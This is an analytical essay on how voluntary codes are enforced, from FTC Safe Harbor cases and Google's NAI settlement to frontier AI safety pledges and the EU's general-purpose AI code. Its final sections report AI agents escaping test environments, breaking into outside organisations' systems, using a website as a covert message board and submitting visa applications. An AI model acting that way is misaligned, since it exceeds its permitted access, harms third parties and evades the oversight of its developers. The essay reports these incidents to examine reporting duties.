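These breaches were easy to prove. An official could compare a company's privacy policy with the Commerce Department's records and see whether the certification was current. National Law Review describes a company that certified in June 2011 and let its certification lapse from June 2012 to January 2014. Throughout the lapse, its website said that it followed "the privacy principles of the U.S.-EU Safe Harbor Framework". The FTC treated this as an implied claim to be a current participant, and did not allege that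 the company had broken any of the principles.

Hunton reports that the FTC also said in January 2014 that the twelve companies' false claims of certification did not necessarily mean they had mishandled anyone's data. So 36 of the 39 cases provide almost no evidence about whether members kept their substantive promises.

The other three cases, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, did concern the principles. To bring such a case, the FTC has to fully investigate what a company does with personal data. Ramirez says that when the FTC investigated a company's privacy practices, it routinely checked whether the company was making Safe Harbor claims and added a charge if it found an apparent breach. A certified company that ignored the principles therefore ran little risk unless something else brought it to the FTC's attention. Three cases in 15 years are far too few to estimate how many companies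 ignored the principles, and the FTC usually keeps an investigation secret if it closes it without action.

Because all 39 companies settled, the FTC never had to prove in a full trial that the false claims were material. One of the companies was Just Bagels Manufacturing, and probably few of its customers chose its bagels because of how it handled European data. The FTC generally presumes that an express claim is material, which makes such cases easier to bring than if it had to survey customers.

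### What the settlements required

The companies that falsely claimed certification typically paid nothing. They agreed not to misrepresent their participation in any privacy or security programme again, and the August 2015 orders carried a civil penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation over the next 20 years. Such an order works like an intermediate step on Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, since the first false claim brings a legally binding warning and a repeat can bring a large fine.

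Google, Facebook and Myspace had to do more. Their orders, also for 20 years, required them to set up comprehensive privacy programmes and undergo regular independent assessments, which went to the FTC.

A company could have avoided the certification cases by renewing on time or deleting the claim from its website. Letting the certification lapse while leaving the claim in place did not end its obligations. Ramirez warned that under Safe Harbor's successor, a company whose privacy policy promised to follow the principles would probably still have to keep that promise even if it had never registered. Under deception law, an advertised promise can therefore still bind a company after its membership ends, whereas X's commitments under the Australian code ended as soon as it was expelled.

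The EU's top court struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, began in 2016 and also relied on companies to certify themselves. This time the Commerce Department promised to send participants questionnaires and look for false claims of membership, and the FTC promised to prioritize the department's referrals. According to JD Supra, the FTC sent warning letters to 13 companies that still claimed to belong to Safe Harbor after Privacy Shield had replaced it. The same report describes a settlement with a company that claimed a Privacy Shield certification after abandoning its application halfway through.

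The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 26 Privacy Shield cases, including ones against Cambridge Analytica, the health app company Flo Health and, in 2022, Twitter. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, and another self-certification scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, replaced it in 2023.

### Google's $22.5 million settlement

The 2012 case against Google is the best-known example of an American authority penalising a company over a voluntary code, though the code played only a small part in it.

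The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail users' information for Google Buzz, a social network, after telling them it would use that information only for Gmail. Google settled in October 2011 and accepted a 20-year order. The order prohibited it from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information, and from misrepresenting its membership of, or compliance with, any privacy or security programme.

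Google was meanwhile placing advertising cookies, small files that track what people do online, on the devices of people using Apple's Safari browser. Safari blocked such cookies by default, and Google had told Safari users that leaving this setting alone "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of its advertising cookie. But Google used an exception in Safari's block to place a temporary cookie from its DoubleClick advertising network. The browser then accepted other DoubleClick cookies, including the one Google had said Safari would block. Inside Privacy recounts that the practice came under public scrutiny after a Wall Street Journal article in February 2012.

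The government's complaint accused Google of breaking the Buzz order in two ways. The court's summary, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*, keeps them apart:

- **The Safari claim.** Google had misled users about whether it would track them and show them targeted adverts. This broke the part of the order about users' control over their information.
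- **The code claim.** Google said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an industry group, and complied with its code. The code required members to give notice of how they collected data, and Google had not told Safari users about the cookies. This broke the part of the order about privacy programmes.

Both statements could have been deceptive under Section 5 without the Buzz order. But the FTC could not normally obtain a civil penalty for a first deception of this kind, though it could for breach of an order. According to JD Supra, the code claim rested on Google's promise in the Buzz settlement not to misrepresent its compliance with private programmes. Without that promise, the FTC could have obtained an order barring Google from repeating the conduct, but probably not $22.5 million.

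The settlement did not divide the money between the two claims. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012) justified the fine on the grounds that Google had misled Safari users about how to avoid targeted advertising. It did not mention the NAI. The code claim alone might have led to a much smaller fine.

The government filed the settlement in August 2012, about six months after the newspaper article. This was faster than most of the cases against X, partly because Google negotiated. The FTC (2012) called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained for a violation of one of its orders.

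The campaign group Consumer Watchdog asked the court to reject the deal. The law allowed up to $16,000 per violation, and the group calculated that the maximum would exceed $3 billion even if only one Safari user in a thousand had seen the false statement. At $16,000 each, $22.5 million covers about 1,400 violations. The FTC replied that the complaint did not allege any financial loss to consumers or significant revenue for Google. In its August statement, the FTC had acknowledged that with a company of Google's size "almost any penalty can be dismissed as insufficient".

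Consumer Watchdog also objected that Google could keep the data it had already collected, and that the settlement allowed it to deny breaking the order. One of the five FTC commissioners, Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement because of the denial. The court approved the settlement in November 2012. It accepted that the old data had little value and that Google had anonymised the internet addresses. It also noted that requiring companies to admit liability would prevent most settlements.

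Google had to make the cookies expire, which ended this practice. Its order also exposed it to fines for 20 years if it falsely claimed to follow the NAI code, and Facebook accepted a similar clause. But neither company had to stay in the NAI, and either could have avoided this kind of charge in future by leaving and no longer mentioning the code.

### Article 6(2)(b) and the ban on false signatories

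The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive explicitly covers breaches of codes of conduct and would probably apply to the hotel-booking site with its code badge and hidden cleaning fee. Article 6(2)(b) covers a breach only if the company has undertaken to be bound by the code and told consumers so, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect what consumers buy.

The online shop from the earlier example would meet these conditions if customers cared enough about their data to shop elsewhere. If it had signed the code but never told customers, it would not be liable under this provision. It is unclear whether a signature on a code body's website counts as telling customers, since the company might say it was addressing the regulator or its peers.

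The EU directive bans false claims to be a signatory outright, so an authority does not have to show any effect on consumers' decisions. The same list of bans, in Annex I of the directive, covers displaying a quality mark without authorisation and falsely claiming that a public body has endorsed a code. A European authority would probably have dealt with most of the 36 false Safe Harbor certifications under these bans, and would have needed Article 6(2)(b) for the three cases about broken principles.

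The ban on falsely claiming to be a signatory does not cover a platform that has signed one commitment in the EU's disinformation code and dropped the others, because its claim to be a signatory is still true. An authority would have to show that the platform's wording misled consumers about how much it had promised.

The directive also covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, and according to the European Commission's 2016 staff guidance, it protects consumers' economic interests. A supermarket that lied to its suppliers about following a late-payment code would therefore be outside the directive, although a member state could extend its own law to protect businesses. Under the same guidance, national authorities and courts judge each case, apart from the practices on the banned list.

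### The German ruling on the pharmaceutical industry's code

A decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 9 September 2010 shows that a code has little force against a company that never signed it. The FSA, a self-regulatory association that German drug companies founded in 2004, had a code that strictly limited the gifts companies could give at industry events. It also sued companies outside the association, including one that had held an event the FSA thought broke the code. The FSA sought an injunction against that company under German unfair competition law.

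The company had not promised to follow the code, so the FSA could not accuse it of breaking a promise. Instead, the FSA argued in effect that the code defined fair behaviour for the whole industry. The appeal court agreed, but the Federal Court of Justice did not.

The court accepted that an association's code can be evidence of what companies in an industry usually do. But departing from usual practice is not automatically unfair, and making it compulsory would harm competition. A code could at most be an indication of unfairness, and a court still had to decide the question under the statute.

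This limit is justified because, if a trade association could turn its code into law for everyone, established companies could write rules that kept out cheaper or more inventive competitors. German law's definition of a code of conduct likewise refers to businesses that "have undertaken to be bound", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation.

The ruling does not settle what happens when a signatory advertises its membership and then breaks the code, which is the situation Article 6(2)(b) covers. An authority needs another law to act against companies that refuse to sign. The British advertising code reaches such companies through media owners' contracts with advertisers.

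### Whether deception law rewards vague promises and silence

The obvious objection to this approach is that it punishes companies for being specific. A company that promises never to sell data takes a legal risk, while a competitor that promises to "respect privacy", or says nothing, takes almost none. Cautious lawyers would write vaguer codes, and fewer companies would advertise that they follow them.

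The Google case supports the objection. The NAI's code required members to "clearly and conspicuously post notice" of how they collected data, which was specific enough for the FTC to check. If the code had only asked members to treat users fairly, the FTC would have found it much harder to argue that Google had misrepresented its compliance. And if Google had never mentioned the NAI or advised Safari users about their settings, it would not have made either of the false statements in the complaint. The cookies would have been just as intrusive, but the FTC would have had to argue that concealing them was itself deceptive or unfair.

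The FTC charged Nomi because it had promised shoppers an opt-out that did not exist. A competitor that tracked people in the same way but promised nothing would have escaped this charge.

American law protects companies that make vague promises less than the EU's code provision does. Section 5 does not require a commitment to be firm, and it covers implied claims. According to the FTC's policy statement, for example, selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. "We respect your privacy" might therefore be deceptive if the company sells customers' medical records. But the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to show what a reasonable consumer took it to mean, so the objection still applies to most disputes about degree.

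Article 7 of the European Union's directive treats leaving out important information as misleading if the average consumer needs it to make an informed decision. A company might break this rule if it advertises its membership of a privacy code but hides that it has opted out of the main commitment. A company that never signed the code and never mentions it probably would not, because consumers rarely need to know about promises a company has not made.

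Lawmakers can also make vague claims risky in themselves. According to the European Commission, a directive that applies from 27 September 2026 amends the rules on unfair practices to help consumers make greener choices. It requires a company that advertises its future environmental performance to have clear and verifiable commitments, a detailed plan and regular checks by an independent expert. A company with no plan could previously claim it would be "carbon neutral by 2040" at relatively little risk, since nobody could prove a breach. Under the directive, that claim is misleading because nobody can check it. The rule covers only environmental claims, and companies remain free to make none.

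A company has less reason to stay silent about following a code when it must promise to follow it to get something else. American companies that relied on Safe Harbor to receive European data had to declare publicly that they followed its principles. Those principles had to be specific enough to satisfy European officials, which also limited how vague the promise could be. The scheme's weakness was that hardly anyone checked what companies did with the data after making the promise.

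## Broken and rewritten safety pledges by frontier AI companies

Under Safe Harbor, the FTC could at least act on a false promise, even if it rarely looked for one. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced AI models, made safety pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024 that no regulator was responsible for checking. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups have since done most of the checking. After a series of AI safety failures alarmed Washington in 2026, the White House asked for another voluntary pledge.

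### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

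The White House said that the companies would start immediately, so they had no later deadline to meet. The first version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

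The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names most of them, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. This time the companies had a deadline to publish their safety frameworks, which were their plans for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Each framework was due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to disclose whether outsiders such as government testing institutes had examined their models, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves.

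The British government publishes the commitments and the list of signatories, but it did not take on enforcement. Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). At the previous summit, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so, which already gave some reason for doubt.

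### Scoring the pledges

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories of the White House commitments on what they had disclosed, using 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The companies averaged 53%. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as breaking a commitment to "advancing privacy". The researchers gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

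OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but had signed only five months before the cut-off at the end of 2024. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Scores were highest for labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but half of the companies made no such content and received those points automatically.

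Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits its other results, because 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five earned more than two of the three available points. Some of these zeros may be excusable, since describing defences in detail also helps thieves. But when companies can't publish the evidence that they kept a commitment, someone needs to inspect it privately, and the White House had not appointed anyone to do so. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should at least have to report what they did within, for example, six months of signing.

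Newer assessments have focused more on the Seoul pledges. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the February deadline that most of the 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. By December 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with a published policy, so at least eight signatories still had not published one ten months after the deadline. The count does not cover whether those 12 companies followed their policies.

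### xAI's missed date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the draft as largely placeholders. xAI promised an updated version by 10 May.

Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that xAI had missed its deadline for a new framework, which The Midas Project had noticed first. The company gave no official explanation, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*. In July it released a new model, Grok 4, without any safety reports, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's finished framework (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline.

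xAI committed a breach when it missed the May date, because the promise was specific and anyone could check it. It repaired the breach by publishing late. Whether it had also missed the earlier Seoul deadline depends on whether a document full of placeholders counts as a framework. Model Republic apparently does not count it, since it calls the August version six months late.

The content of the framework may matter more than the delay. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model was a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have met this condition. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the test also has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so it would be hard to call even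 a very weak one a breach.

No government is known to have taken formal action over the missed date. By 30 December, xAI (2025) had revised the framework again and stated that it complied with California's new frontier AI law. That law applies to large developers whether or not they have signed a voluntary code.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. At Seoul, Google had promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing card in April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, said the model had undergone "pre-release testing".

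PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, has published a timeline of what followed. Google published its first safety report almost a month after the public could use the model, and did not mention outside testing in it. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers". It did not name them then or in any technical report it published up to June, nor did it state in those reports whether any government had been involved.

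On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They described a "failure to honour" the commitments and "a troubling breach of trust", as quoted in Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. The letter, which PauseAI's British branch organised and gave first to TIME, said the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Google DeepMind has since confirmed that it did not give Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to the model before release.

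The report's lateness is the weaker part of the complaint. Google had promised to report publicly, but not by the day of release, so it could argue that publishing a few weeks later kept the promise. Even PauseAI says only that the delay violated the "spirit" of the commitment. Still, people were using the model during those weeks, and a safety report is most useful to them before they start.

The complaint about outside testing is much stronger than the one about the late safety report, which is better described as a delay than a breach. Google had promised to disclose whether governments took part in the testing, and it breached that promise by not saying for months, even when reporters asked. Answering would have done little more than embarrass the company.

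The parliamentarians could criticise Google but had no power over it, and they were not speaking for the government. The British government is not known to have taken formal action, although it had co-hosted the summit and its institute was one of the testers the promise was about.

Model Republic reports that after this criticism, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think model. When asked about its safety, Google first pointed to tests of the previous model, then said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations". A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, which suggested that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, the public had used the model for seven days before Google documented it, a shorter delay than in 2025.

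### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote its own pledge, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran the safety procedures.

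Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for having outsiders review them. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

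European carmakers faced a similar problem, since a company that cut its emissions alone paid the whole cost while the industry's average barely moved. Anthropic goes further and argues that acting alone could do harm as well as achieve little. That may be right, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive. Semafor reports that a board member defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the old promise was valuable to outsiders because it bound the company.

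On the public evidence, this was a revision and not a breach. Anthropic would have broken the old policy by training a model past one of the levels without the required safeguards while the policy was in force, and changing the text does not show that it did so. The original policy also committed the company to regular updates. However, Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. Their complaint is a reasonable basis for deciding how far to trust the next promise, but it does not identify a broken commitment that a regulator could enforce.

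Anthropic was also still a signatory of the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. In practice this promise adds little, because a company that sets its own thresholds can change what the promise requires by rewriting its policy.

Anthropic announced the new version on the day it took effect and keeps the old versions on its website. This openness makes a deception case unlikely, since the company did not keep advertising a promise it had dropped. No government is known to have taken formal action over the revision. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

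### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing". Outsiders would evaluate the companies' work, and independent board members would oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

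The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column covers how an outsider could tell whether a company had met each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
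| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Barely, since the promise is only to aim |

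*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January. Under that wording, a company whose committee never met could say that it had tried.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) states that missing a date carries no penalty. Meeting one may not mean much either, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its pledge by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, even if the first report arrived two years later.

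The task force can still make it uncomfortable for companies to miss a deadline. In October its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning was about reporting incidents and came after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week, so the companies had little reason to expect more than public criticism.

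Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that Trump chose the chairman of the FTC, which does have enforcement powers, to help run the task force. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, provided it was likely to affect what customers did. A company that admitted it was running late, or said nothing, would be much harder to pursue.

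Legislation is the other possible consequence. The Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. As with the European carmakers, the threat of a law gives the companies a reason to meet the dates only if they take it seriously. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 15 October the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline.

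## The EU's general-purpose AI code and the first incidents after signature

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the White House Accord, but it sets out ways for companies to meet duties they already have under EU law. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025. In the summer of 2026, each disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By early December, the European Commission had questioned both companies but had not found that either had breached the code or the law.

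### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers every company that provides a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. Article 53 sets the basic duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers must document their models, share information with companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

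Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against cyberattack. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* requires them to report "without undue delay".

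The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the extra duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

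The Act does not specify how thoroughly a company must test a model or how many days count as undue delay. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies such details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, for example, a signatory writes a safety framework, approves it at least two weeks before releasing a model, and notifies the AI Office of it. The Seoul commitments asked companies for a similar document, but no authority was responsible for checking it.

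A signatory can break the code without breaking the law. Suppose it promises to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and takes eight. The Commission can fine it for the delay only by showing that eight days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. The five-day promise would help the Commission argue this, because it shows what companies in the same position considered feasible.

### What signing gains

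A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties. Under *Article 55*, a provider that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission also warned in its 2025 guidelines that these providers may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

Signing can also affect the size of a fine. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must take code commitments into account when it sets the amount, but the article does not state in which direction. A signatory that had made a serious effort to follow the code would presumably ask for a lower fine, but a signature might count against a company that had ignored a specific commitment. The Commission can fine a company only for intentional or negligent conduct, and a company that has agreed to a five-day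 deadline can hardly claim that it did not know what regulators expected.

Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It must still meet all the Act's requirements for providers of models like its own. If a Meta model with systemic risk caused a serious cybersecurity breach, Meta would have to report it without undue delay, although it hasn't promised to do so within five days as signatories have. If it took longer than that, the Commission could ask why. A platform that refuses to sign the Australian misinformation code has no comparable duty.

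xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has therefore made the same commitments on incident reporting as OpenAI and Anthropic, but must find another way to show that it meets the rules on documentation and copyright.

### The Commission's powers and the maximum fine

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, up to the following limit:

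maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could fine a provider with a turnover of €12 billion in the preceding financial year up to 3 per cent of that, or €360 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If the relevant year is the one before the decision, a long inquiry raises the limit for a fast-growing company. If the same provider's turnover rose to €30 billion the following year, a decision taken one year later could bring a fine of up to €900 million.

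The maximum percentage for fines is 3%, half the 6% in the Digital Services Act. A company that earns a large share of its income in Europe could lose much more from having to withdraw its best model than from the fine.

The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a formal request for information or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Such a case would be much easier to prove than a failure to reduce a systemic risk. The CMA likewise fined Euro Car Parks for not answering questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request that the Commission sends before fining a company for not answering.

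Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### A cooperative first year and a small staff

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market generally have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, which gave companies time to prepare, the AI Office could ask questions but not punish anyone. It received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assessed and reduced risks.

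The AI Office wants to keep supervising through dialogue. In its published FAQ, the European Commission calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It would use its formal powers if dialogue were not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the first year from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the supervision "very cooperative".

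Ayres and Braithwaite recommended this approach, and the AI Office has most of the intermediate steps that a code body such as DIGI lacks. But confidential dialogue leaves little public evidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell which companies improved their practices during the year or which problems the AI Office let pass.

The AI Office's size may limit its enforcement. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff a few days before the office's enforcement powers took effect. A year earlier, the experts who led the code's drafting had called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They praised the staff's ability but said that constant deadlines left nobody free to follow frontier AI development. They also wanted higher pay and faster recruitment,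 as at Britain's AI Security Institute.

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national regulators, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, supports the office's work on testing. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal because many of the code's commitments concern things that only a company's own staff can see.

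### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google had also disclosed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

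The public learned of these incidents from the three companies themselves, not from a regulator or a whistleblower. But a disclosure on a company's website does not replace the report that signatories have promised to send to the AI Office by a fixed deadline, which depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
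| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The deadline also applies if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. In exceptional circumstances, the company may take longer.

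If a company learns on 1 July that its model has hacked another firm, it has until 6 July to file a first report covering the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its response. While the problem remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, so the next is due by 3 August. If it resolves the problem on 20 August, its final report, including a root cause analysis, is due by 19 October. Under the code, reporting an incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which removes one reason not to report.

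### What OpenAI reported and did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Whether the company met the five-day deadline depends on when it realised its models were involved and when the report arrived. OpenAI did not formally report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September). In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

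The other concerned RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account alleging that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, though it also notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The spokesperson confirmed only that there was no report, and no authority has decided that OpenAI had to file one.

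Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since OpenAI reported only the most serious of its known incidents. The inference is reasonable given three cases, but if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is correct, a company that interpreted the duty broadly might have made the same choices.

On 16 September, five days after the researchers published, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Earlier that month, the Commission had warned the industry about reporting, but OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and from current and former employees of AI companies, so we cannot credit the change to the Commission alone.

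The RubyGems case also shows that it is hard for outsiders to see a breach of this part of the code, whereas anyone could see that the button on X was missing and the xAI framework was late. EU law keeps incident reports confidential, so if a company misses a deadline or never files a report, the public will usually find out only if someone else discovers the incident and a journalist then asks the Commission about it.

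### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident by its results: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to this list, but under its glossary, the Act's definition applies wherever the Act defines a term. A company could therefore argue that a break-in that damaged nothing and exposed nobody's personal data was not a serious incident, even though the code has a deadline for reporting cyberattacks.

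This argument is weaker for a company that has signed the code. The code names cyberattacks, and signatories agreed to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The five-day deadline would serve no purpose if nobody ever had to report such incidents. A provider that has not signed has accepted neither the deadline nor this way of reading the text, so it could rely on the Act's definition alone.

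The European Commission (2025) drafted guidelines on reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act, which concerns high-risk AI systems. Companies might borrow ideas from them, but a provider deciding whether to report an escaped test model needs to know what the separate duty in Article 55 requires.

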